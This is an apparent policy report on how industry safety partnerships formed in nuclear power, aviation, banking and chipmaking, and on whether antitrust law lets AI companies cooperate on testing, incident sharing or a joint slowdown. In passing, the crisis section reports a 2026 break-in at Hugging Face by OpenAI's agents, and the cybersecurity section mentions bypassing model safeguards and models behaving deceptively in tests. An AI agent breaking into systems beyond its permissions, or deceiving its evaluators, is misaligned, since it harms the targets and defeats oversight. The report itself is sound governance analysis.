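The American chip makers were all losing sales to the same Japanese companies, and better production lines helped them win those sales back. AI companies have no shared rival that better safety would help them beat. A foreign competitor might unite them, but probably to build more capable systems faster, which would make safety work that delayed a release harder to defend. An accident that damaged the whole industry's reputation would be a closer equivalent to Japanese competition, but companies may not act on that risk until one happens.

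SEMATECH's members also found a problem in the machines they all bought, rather than in their own products. AI companies share suppliers too, including chipmakers, security equipment makers, and outside firms that test models. They could jointly pay for better security hardware or testing tools without showing each other how they train their models. Work on how a model behaves is more like AT&T's manufacturing process, because the method may be part of what the company sells. The chip industry's experience suggests starting with suppliers and leaving work on model behavior until later, even though it may matter more for safety.

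SEMATECH's public funding would be harder for an AI safety partnership to match. At $100 million a year, it was ten times CAISI's present budget, even before adjusting for inflation. DARPA could demand a better plan because it was paying half of SEMATECH's costs. A government body that contributes little money has to rely on expertise or legal powers for influence.

SEMATECH's rules against free-riding would also be hard to copy. Its members could get new equipment before other companies, which gave them a reason to pay. A safety body could likewise withhold a test for dangerous abilities from nonmembers, but nonmembers' models would then be less safe, and the public would bear much of the risk.

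## Nuclear, aviation and cybersecurity partnerships

The chip makers worked together to win back sales. Nuclear operators, airlines and banks had a problem more like that of AI companies, because one company's accident or break-in could hurt all the others. Their joint bodies took from ten months to more than a decade to form.

| Body | First proposal | Agreement | First joint output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
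| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | April or May 1979 | December 1979 | March 1980 | 10 or 11 months |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) | February 1997 | 1998 | Late 1998 | Almost two years |
| Pooled airline flight data (ASIAS) | 1996 | 2007 | About 2008 | About 12 years |
| Banks' information-sharing centre (FS-ISAC) | October 1997 | October 1999 | By February 2000 | Up to 28 months |

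INPO's starting date is when the industry saw the need for it, according to its chairman. This was probably a little before anyone publicly proposed it.

### How nuclear operators founded INPO in under a year

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but that autumn Selby, the head of a Michigan utility, said in his speech *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events* that nuclear power was "on trial, probably for its life".

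The industry already had organisations that could respond. In April its main trade association formed a committee of eight senior executives to direct the response. A committee of a second association recommended founding INPO, and the vice chairman of the industry's research institute led the planning. The institute also set up a centre to analyse the accident, and the centre published a 380-page report by the end of July.

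The planners' *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* had already specified about six inspection teams, a staff of 200 and a budget of $11 million a year. That autumn, a presidential commission added pressure by urging the industry to set and police its own standards, but the planning had started months earlier.

According to the transcript of a March 1980 briefing by INPO's leaders, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), 54 of about 64 eligible utilities had already paid their dues and none had refused. INPO had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities. It told the regulator's advisers that it helped write a report on an incident at a Florida plant that March and completed its first official inspections in May and June (Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, 1980).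 By December 1981 it had inspected 50 operating plants and its budget had grown to $32 million, according to *INPO status and evaluation program*.

In the participation game in section 2, each company wants to stay out while the others join. The nuclear utilities had several reasons not to stay out.

Most of the utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, so they could help another utility run its reactors better without losing customers. The president had also asked state regulators to let utilities recover safety spending quickly through their rates. Dues were low too. Each utility paid about $39,000 to join, another $39,000 for each site and $19,500 for each reactor, so a utility with one site and two reactors paid about $117,000.

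The utilities also depended on each other's safety. A second accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant, so even a utility that ran its own reactors perfectly had reason to worry about the worst operator. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, takes its title from this problem. The utilities' situation resembled the game in section 3, in which the lowest effort sets everyone's result, except that the utilities could inspect the weakest member and help it improve.

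Insurance gave utilities another reason to join INPO. The industry was setting up a mutual insurer to cover the cost of buying replacement electricity after an accident. Starting six months after the accident, it would pay $2 million a week for a year and $1 million a week for a second year, or about $156 million in all. INPO would eventually certify which utilities could keep this cover. But the insurer had not opened when most utilities paid their first dues, so insurance can explain their early support only if they anticipated it.

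The regulator mattered too, because no utility could run a reactor without its licence. Utilities that failed to police themselves could expect stricter rules.

### Peer review and ratings

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. By then INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more weeks writing up and reviewing their findings.

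The plant then had to say how it would fix each problem. After an early inspection of a Carolina Power and Light plant, for example, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations presented its findings on 6 March 1981, went over the company's responses with its managers on 19 May, and asked the company to report its improvements in writing as it made them.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A grade of 5 meant a shutdown. About 40% of sites received a 1, and INPO congratulated those sites at a dinner afterwards. The mutual insurer could see the grades and charged plants with better grades less.

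Grades can change quickly. According to IBEW, the electrical workers' union, an Arkansas plant that was reportedly near the bottom with a 3 had improved to a 1 two years later.

INPO's first president told the regulator in 1980 that inspection results would be part of the public record. By 2011 only chief executives and site managers could see the results, although INPO told the regulator about serious problems. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but it means outsiders cannot check the quality of the inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has said that some inspections lacked rigour and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

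INPO took much longer to gain power over its members than to start work. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees slept on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the regulator eventually ordered the plant to shut. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO formed in under a year by the measure in section 1, but it was more than eight years old when it showed that it could help remove a member's managers. It needed the regulator to do so.

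American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). It is hard to say how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) contributed to this increase, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period.

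AI companies fear each other's accidents, as the nuclear utilities did. There are also far fewer leading AI companies than there were nuclear utilities, which should make agreement easier. But AI companies compete for the same customers, don't need an American licence to release a model, and don't all depend on one insurer. This makes them more like oil companies. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought an INPO for oil would be harder to set up because oil companies were more varied, feared antitrust claims and did not want rivals to see their technology. An inspector from a rival AI company could learn far more valuable things than one utility could learn from another's control room.

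### Airlines and the target of 80%

In 1996, the crashes of a ValuJet flight in Florida and a TWA flight off New York killed 340 people. President Clinton appointed a commission under Vice President Al Gore, which in February 1997 called on government and industry to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years. Airlines and manufacturers were already forming their own safety group, and in 1998 they joined the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to create CAST. Pilots' unions also took part.

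CAST's teams study past accidents of one type, such as crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into a mountain. They list what went wrong in each one and rank possible fixes by how many of the accidents each would probably have prevented and how practical it is. CAST then chooses a set of fixes, and each member promises to carry out its share. One of the first fixes was equipment that warns pilots of high ground ahead. The first analysis, which covered these crashes into mountains, was ready by about the end of 1998.

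According to the FAA, the risk of dying on an American airline flight had fallen by 83% by about 2008. The target, however, was for the rate of fatal accidents, whereas fatality risk gives more weight to crashes that kill most of the people on board. American airlines also had only a few fatal accidents a year to begin with, so a single crash could change the result noticeably.

The FAA attributes the improvement partly to newer aircraft and regulations, and it required the terrain-warning equipment. Still, CAST helped direct money to the fixes most likely to save lives, and its members had agreed on a target that outsiders could check.

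### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

When crashes are rare, airlines learn slowly from them, so they also need reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing 92 people. About six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

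The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Its system works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened on a form. Their name and contact details go on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the person with questions. They pass reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities, and these reports get no protection.
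3. The analysts remove the strip, stamp it with the date and return it to the sender. NASA keeps no copy.
4. They delete the names of people and airlines and make dates, times and other revealing details less precise.
5. They put the cleaned report in a database that anyone can search, and send out warnings about urgent hazards.

The returned strip is proof that the person sent a report. If the FAA later learns of the mistake from another source, it will still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they sent the report within ten days, the mistake was unintentional, and they had not broken the rules in the previous five years. FAA rules also forbid the agency to use the reports themselves as evidence for a penalty, except in cases of crimes or accidents.

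Many airlines run similar programmes. A committee from the airline, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept each report, and an accepted report usually protects the employee from punishment by the airline and the FAA. Airlines also download data from their aircraft after flights, but normally only a designated gatekeeper, often from the pilots' union, can link a flight to its crew.

The FAA proposed a network for sharing this kind of information in 1996, but the main American pool, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), did not open until 2007. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds the data. Airlines remove identities before sharing it, and a board with members from the FAA and the industry approves each study. An airline can compare its record with the industry's average, but not with a named rival's. The FAA has agreed not to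 use the pool to punish anyone, and federal law lets the agency withhold voluntarily submitted safety information from the public.

Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) took much longer than the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), probably mainly because it needed airlines and unions to hand over records that could end careers or support lawsuits, while CAST could begin with published accident reports.

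Pooled data is useful only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found, using data available before the crash, that helicopters and airliners had come worryingly close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years.

Airlines pool safety data even though they compete hard for passengers, which shows that direct rivals can do so. But dozens of airlines fly the same few types of aircraft, so readers can't tell which airline a report came from just because it mentions a Boeing 737. There are only a few leading AI companies, each with its own models, so readers could often guess which company a report came from even without its name.

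The FAA's promise is also valuable because the FAA could otherwise take away a pilot's licence. An AI researcher has no licence to lose, and AI companies may worry more about lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers. A regulator can't rule those out, so companies would need legal protection or a third party that keeps their reports secret.

### The banks' centre and the 2015 law

In October 1997 a presidential commission on critical infrastructure proposed a centre where companies and government would exchange warnings of cyberattacks. In May 1998 President Clinton signed a directive encouraging industries to set up such centres. Banks and other financial companies opened the first, FS-ISAC, in October 1999, 17 months after the directive.

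The centre was useful almost at once. In February 2000 attackers knocked Yahoo, eBay and other large websites offline, and the Associated Press reported that the centre had warned its members several days earlier. The banks had not passed the warnings on to law enforcement. Members could share reports with each other anonymously, and they feared what the government might do with those reports.

Companies also worried that sharing could bring lawsuits, and it took Congress years to pass a law to protect them. The House of Representatives passed one bill in 2012 and another in 2013, but neither got through the Senate. Privacy groups objected that companies would hand customers' data to intelligence agencies, an objection that gained force in June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much data those agencies already collected. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December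 2015, 17 years after the directive and six months after the government disclosed that hackers had stolen the personnel records of millions of federal employees.

The Act covers technical information about threats, such as the address of a malicious server, and ways to defend against them. A company that follows its rules gets several protections:

- Nobody can successfully sue it for sharing the information.
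- Exchanging the information with other companies for cybersecurity purposes does not violate antitrust law. (The federal antitrust agencies had already said in 2014 that such sharing was unlikely to cause problems.)
- The public can't obtain what it gave the government through freedom-of-information requests.
- The company keeps its trade secrets and legal privileges.
- Regulators can't use the information to take action against its lawful activities.

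In return, it must first remove personal information that it knows has nothing to do with the threat.

These protections did not persuade many companies to contribute. The Department of Homeland Security built an automated system for exchanging threat information. In 2018, Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sending anything to it, although about 190 had signed up to receive its warnings. In 2024, the department's inspector general found that information shared through the system had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. Earlier audits had found that many warnings lacked the context recipients needed to act on them.

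Some companies may have been free-riding, since they could receive warnings through the government's system without contributing any. Others may have had nothing to send because they lacked the staff to spot new attacks, and some preferred to use their industry's centre, where they knew the other members. The figures show that legal protection was not enough to get companies to send many warnings to the government's system, but they don't measure how much companies shared elsewhere.

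### The law's lapses since 2025

The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, before Congress extended it to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending bill then kept it in force until 11 December, which was still the expiry date when Bureaucracy Times published *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) on 23 November.

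The short extension had little opposition. ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* reports that the spending bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. A longer extension has stalled, partly because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists on adding a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

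The House has also passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision. But MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a vote to begin debating the Senate's version failed in July. The November elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers, made the bill's future even less certain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

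The dispute already affects work on AI. The Treasury has started a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, where companies and government agencies work together to find and fix software flaws quickly as AI makes them easier to exploit. Industry groups say the administration considers the programme at risk if the Act lapses. A company's lawyers may hesitate to approve a long-term arrangement when its legal protection could end within weeks.

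Of the three industries, cybersecurity is the closest match for AI. AI companies face many of the same attackers, and a warning about stolen passwords or a malicious program reveals little about how a company trains its models. The 2015 Act probably covers such warnings. It may also cover some ways to bypass a model's safeguards, because its definition of a threat includes methods of defeating a security control. It is much less likely to cover a discovery that a model behaves deceptively in tests when nobody is attacking it.

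### Does it take a crisis?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) both formed after disasters, but these two cases can't establish the common claim that rivals set up a safety body only after a disaster. Testing it would also require looking at disasters that didn't lead to a safety body and at any bodies that formed without a disaster.

In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. It burned for hours and disabled many of the plant's safety systems. The regulator wrote new fire rules, but the utilities did not create a body like INPO, even though they competed with each other no more than in 1979, when they founded INPO after the Three Mile Island accident. The fire frightened the public much less than Three Mile Island did, so it was a weaker test of the claim,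 but it shows that a serious accident in a suitable industry may not be enough to produce a partnership.

The oil industry is a stronger counterexample. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska, the largest spill in American waters until Deepwater Horizon. Congress passed a new law and Exxon overhauled its own safety system, but the industry set up no body to inspect its members' drilling. Companies also promised large sums for research on cleaning up spills, but the Deepwater Horizon commission found that these promises "were soon forgotten as memories dimmed".

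FS-ISAC is the best example here of a body that formed without a crisis. The commission that proposed it arose partly from the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, but banks founded the centre before any cyberattack had seriously damaged the financial system. The Internet Engineering Task Force (see section 4) also began without a disaster, though it does not oversee safety. ASIAS started when flying in the United States was safer than it had ever been.

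The claim is therefore false as a rule, but partnerships seem to form faster after a crisis. INPO took less than a year, while FS-ISAC took more than two and ASIAS more than a decade. The war of attrition model predicts this when a crisis raises the losses from delay more than it raises what each side hopes to win. Four bodies are too few to measure the effect, and INPO had other advantages, including an industry with little competition.

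Similar crises can lead to very different delays. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, nuclear operators did not found an international counterpart to INPO until May 1989. They had INPO to copy, and Chernobyl was a far worse accident than the one that prompted its founding, but they had to reach agreement across many countries and Cold War divisions.

Whether an accident pushes companies to cooperate depends more on whether it threatens the whole industry's business than on how many people it kills. Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it put every reactor's future in doubt. By that standard, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would push AI companies to cooperate only if it made them fear losing customers or the freedom to release models.

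A crisis also affects what kind of body forms. In July 2010, three months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, four of the largest oil companies created the Marine Well Containment Company and promised it $1 billion. They agreed quickly partly because they only had to pay for equipment to capture oil from a damaged well, and did not have to let rivals inspect their rigs. But the equipment suited a spill much like the last one. An AI safety body founded in the weeks after an accident could also be too narrowly designed around that accident, unless someone had already planned a broader one.

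## What competition law lets AI companies do together

Companies that want to work together on safety first have to ask their lawyers whether the law allows it. American antitrust law is a real obstacle to an agreement to slow AI development. It is a much smaller obstacle to joint testing or sharing reports of faults, where companies mostly fear a lawsuit they would probably win. A company that never wanted to cooperate can also cite the law as an excuse, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it really fears a lawsuit.

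### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also applies only to agreements, so an AI company that delays a model on its own does not violate it, even if its rivals notice and do the same.

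Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as unlawful in themselves, or "per se". This means they condemn such an agreement without asking whether it did harm or had a good purpose.

Most other agreements come under the rule of reason, which, as Felstead notes, applies in most American antitrust cases. The Supreme Court's current version has three steps. Suppose two AI companies test each other's unreleased models for dangerous abilities, and a customer sues them:

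1. The customer must show that the testing substantially harmed competition, perhaps because each company learned the other's plans and then competed less hard.
2. The companies can answer that the testing improved their products.
3. The customer can still win by showing that the companies could have made the same improvement with less harm to competition, for example by letting an outside laboratory run the tests.

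Courts can judge even a restriction that would be unlawful by itself under the rule of reason if it is reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project. The two companies could probably promise not to copy what they learn about each other's models. A promise to hold both models back for a year would be much harder to defend, because the testing doesn't require it. A promise to wait three weeks until the tests are finished falls in between.

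The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the law, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, which can send executives to prison for up to ten years. State attorneys general, private companies and customers can also sue, and private plaintiffs bring most of the cases. Those who win normally receive three times the damages they prove.

### Why safety is a weak defence

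The most important case for AI safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether low bids made buildings less safe. It held that Congress had chosen competition, and that companies could not justify restricting it by arguing that it was harmful.

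In 1990 the Court was just as strict with about 100 lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants. They had refused to take new cases until the city raised their very low fees. The Court ruled that the boycott was illegal in itself, however good the cause.

Under these cases, companies can still point to safety when their cooperation improves what they sell, since a safer product is a better product. This argument works well for joint testing but badly for an agreed slowdown, because to defend a slowdown, companies would have to argue that competing at full speed is too dangerous, which is close to what the engineers argued.

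The Court assumed that competition leads to better products, and it left any exception to Congress even though a badly designed bridge can kill people who did not hire the engineer. The companies could reply that this assumption fails when most of the harm from a bad product falls on people who never bought it, but that argument would probably be weak because the same is true of bridges.

### Cooperation sorted by risk

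| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk | What could change the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities and attacks | Low | Higher if reports include release dates, prices or customers |
| Joint testing | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones | Lower if an outside body runs the tests and keeps the results from product teams |
| Common safety standards | Moderate | Higher if the standard shuts out smaller companies |
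| Agreed release dates | High | Lower if a joint project needs a short delay |
| Agreed slowdown | Highest | None if a law requires the companies to slow down |

Felstead thinks that testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and building models together for safety research are all unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. He thinks such concerns would arise, for example, if two leading companies set a minimum price for their safest models so that they could afford safety research, or if two companies agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers.

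Safety standards carry more legal risk than they appear to because companies can use them to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring feared competition from plastic pipe. They recruited new members to a fire safety association, paid for them to attend its annual meeting, and narrowly defeated a proposal to allow plastic in its model building code. Their stated reason was that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes. A plastic-pipe maker sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. An AI standard that required every developer to run tests costing $50 million could raise similar suspicions if only the companies that wrote it could afford them.

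The risk of a slowdown depends heavily on how companies arrange it. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) describes four ways for AI companies to stop work after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and Felstead assesses each one:

- **Each company decides for itself, under public pressure.** This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
- **The companies sign a contract to pause.** A court could well treat this as an agreement to limit output and find it unlawful in itself.
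- **Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor.** If one company's model fails, the auditor tells the others to pause too. This still looks like a joint limit on output, but an independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.
- **A law or regulation requires the pause.** Companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other company would presumably have to accept its help, which could turn the promise into an agreement. Felstead thinks that agreement might be unlawful, although the promise is so vague that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

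The law firm Holland & Knight advises companies to be careful how they frame an agreement. A court would see a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to invest in safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise carries less legal risk but does less to relieve the pressure to race, because either company could still release its model early.

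### The existing protections and their gaps

The broadest protection for joint research is the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which created the register of joint ventures described in section 4. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. Courts must judge the joint ventures it covers by the rule of reason. If the members notify the government, anyone who successfully sues them can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages, and the members may be able to recover their legal fees if they win.

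Notifying the government can matter even when a lawsuit is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a joint testing project would be worth $5 million to an AI company, and its lawyers see a 1% chance that customers will sue and prove $200 million in damages. Tripled, those damages would be $600 million, for an average cost of $6 million, so the company stays out. If the companies notify the government, the damages are not tripled, the average cost falls to $2 million, and the project is worth joining.

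Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover companies that design safety tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. But it does not cover agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, so it probably would not cover a joint pause. He suggests that Congress add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review. The Act's main protection applies only to companies that make or carry out a contract, so it may not protect informal cooperation. The part on standards protects the standards body but not the companies that take part in its work.

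According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, the 2014 statement on cyber threats mentioned in section 6 covered the same kind of technical information as the later law, but not prices, output or business plans. A similar statement on AI could cover faults in models and ways to get around their safeguards, but it would not settle whether companies may agree on release dates or the pace of development.

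To get a business review letter, a company describes a specific plan to the Justice Department, which replies that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Felstead suggests that the possibility of the third answer may have discouraged AI companies from asking, because they would have more doubt than before and the government would know their plans. Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, points out that applicants must also hand over "all relevant data" and anything else the department requests.

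On 8 July 2026 the Justice Department relaunched its business review letters with an "open invitation" to companies. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had given in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, treat the two events together as a lesson in how much companies can rely on such letters. The department had always reserved the right to change its mind, and A&O Shearman's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026) reports the department's reminder that a letter describes its intentions only on the day it is written. Still, the 1987 letter lasted 39 years, and an AI testing agreement might need protection for only two or three.

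The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection than a business review letter because it can also protect companies from private lawsuits. Under section 708, the president can approve voluntary agreements that help with national defence, and the companies involved then have a defence against antitrust claims over actions they take to carry them out. The government used this section in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. But an agreement needs the administration's approval, and President Trump has rejected calls to limit AI development. He might be more willing to approve an agreement on protecting AI companies from foreign spies.

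Companies also used to have general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which the two agencies published in 2000. These included "safety zones" where the agencies would normally presume that cooperation was lawful. One zone covered companies with no more than 20% of a market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could take its place. Two leading AI companies might have met the second test, but a partnership of all the leading companies could not, since too few rivals would remain outside. The guidelines therefore offered more assurance to the incomplete partnerships that section 2 predicted than to one that everyone joined.

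The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what should replace them, and the department complained that the withdrawal had left companies without guidance. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were still working on new guidelines in July. They do not appear to have published any since.

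New federal guidance would not bind the states or private plaintiffs, though a court might find it persuasive. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia asked federal agencies not to make special rules for particular industries. The states included California, where several leading AI companies are based. The attorneys general also opposed automatic protection for information that passes through an intermediary or combines data from several companies. A safety body that collects incident reports and removes the companies' names would rely on both methods.

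### Do AI companies need a waiver?

The debate over a waiver became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He wrote that the government didn't need to join talks between the companies but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The best argument for his request is that the companies have legal ways to do almost everything except what he considers most important, which is slowing down together. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals that don't, and the companies can't promise each other to slow down without legal risk.

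Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Much of what they could do doesn't require one. For example, each company can let independent evaluators inspect its systems without agreeing on anything with its rivals. An exemption could also take a very long time, as the cybersecurity law in section 6 did. But Altman was talking about starting the work, and an agreement among the companies to limit AI development would still raise problems under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

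Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, distrusts the request. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said. A moat is anything that keeps competitors away from an established business. He worries that regulation would make it expensive for new companies to enter the market, while an exemption would let existing ones stop competing with each other. The experiment on research contracts in section 3 gives his concern some support, since sellers who agreed only on research also raised their prices.

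Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thinks existing law can accommodate cooperation on safety, and he said that anyone at a leading AI company who had a concern "would get a meeting". His department was also considering new guidance. A meeting would take the companies little effort and might clear up specific doubts quickly, but it would not bind the department. In July Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, so a different official may decide what the department does.

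Two Biden administration officials also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, argued that existing law already lets the government act against dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that genuine work on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Kanter's argument is persuasive for joint testing and warnings about attacks. It is less persuasive for the pace of development, because it assumes that a company can stay careful while its rivals rush ahead, and the race model in section 2 gives reason to doubt that.

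Felstead agrees that most safety cooperation would survive a court challenge, but he wants the law made clearer because of the deterrent effect described in section 1. In 2024 Anthropic asked for guidance on how AI companies could coordinate on safety without violating antitrust law. Felstead also supports a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would exempt companies when they exchange information or help each other to prevent or investigate dangers from advanced AI. The institute would still let the government ask a court to stop harmful conduct that fell under the exemption, which partly answers Ferguson. But the exemption probably wouldn't cover a joint pause, so it would give Amodei only part of what he wants.

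How narrow a waiver the companies want is disputed. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The same day, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes give the companies more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

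In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance, and several suggested business review letters. One pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber chose the experts and did not say how many answered, so these informed opinions don't show what the profession as a whole thinks.

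The panel's experts also agree less than they appear to. When one says that existing law can handle a coordinated slowdown, that may mean courts would allow a careful slowdown, or that they would rightly forbid it. One member argued that *Professional Engineers* may prevent courts and agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. If so, the agencies could not make a slowdown lawful by issuing guidance. They could only promise not to sue, and subscribers and states could still sue.

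### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in a federal court in California. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

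The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they also cite a statement, signed in July by senior staff at several AI companies, that competitive pressure was too strong for one company to slow down alone. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

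The plaintiffs' theory closely follows *Professional Engineers*. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that rivals may not decide among themselves that "competition is too dangerous". Their case would be strong if the companies had signed a contract to slow down.

The weak point in the plaintiffs' case is whether the companies agreed to anything. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to give facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by several companies isn't enough. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", which may be no more than a shared opinion. His one definite promise was to admit independent evaluators, which doesn't require OpenAI to slow down. The July statement also asked governments to act, which the plaintiffs accept companies may do. The plaintiffs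 would have a stronger case if private messages showed the companies agreeing on how much to slow down, or when. They would also have to show that their subscriptions lost value, which means estimating how good the models would have become without an agreement.

On 8 November, Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still described the case only as a new lawsuit, and no ruling appears to have followed. Even if the companies win, they will have paid lawyers to defend public statements about safety. Their lawyers now have a concrete reason to advise executives to say less to each other, including about joint work that is probably lawful.

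### Do the White House Accord's meetings give legal cover?

The White House Accord of September 2026 includes a line on regular meetings between the companies that signed it. Meeting is legal, and companies that meet at the government's request can show that they had an innocent reason to do so. But the Accord is a voluntary statement, not a law, so it can't authorize agreements that section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids.

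In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline together to keep its price from falling. They argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and gone along with them. The Supreme Court ruled that informal approval by officials gave the companies no immunity from antitrust law. For immunity, they would have needed approval under the procedure Congress had set.

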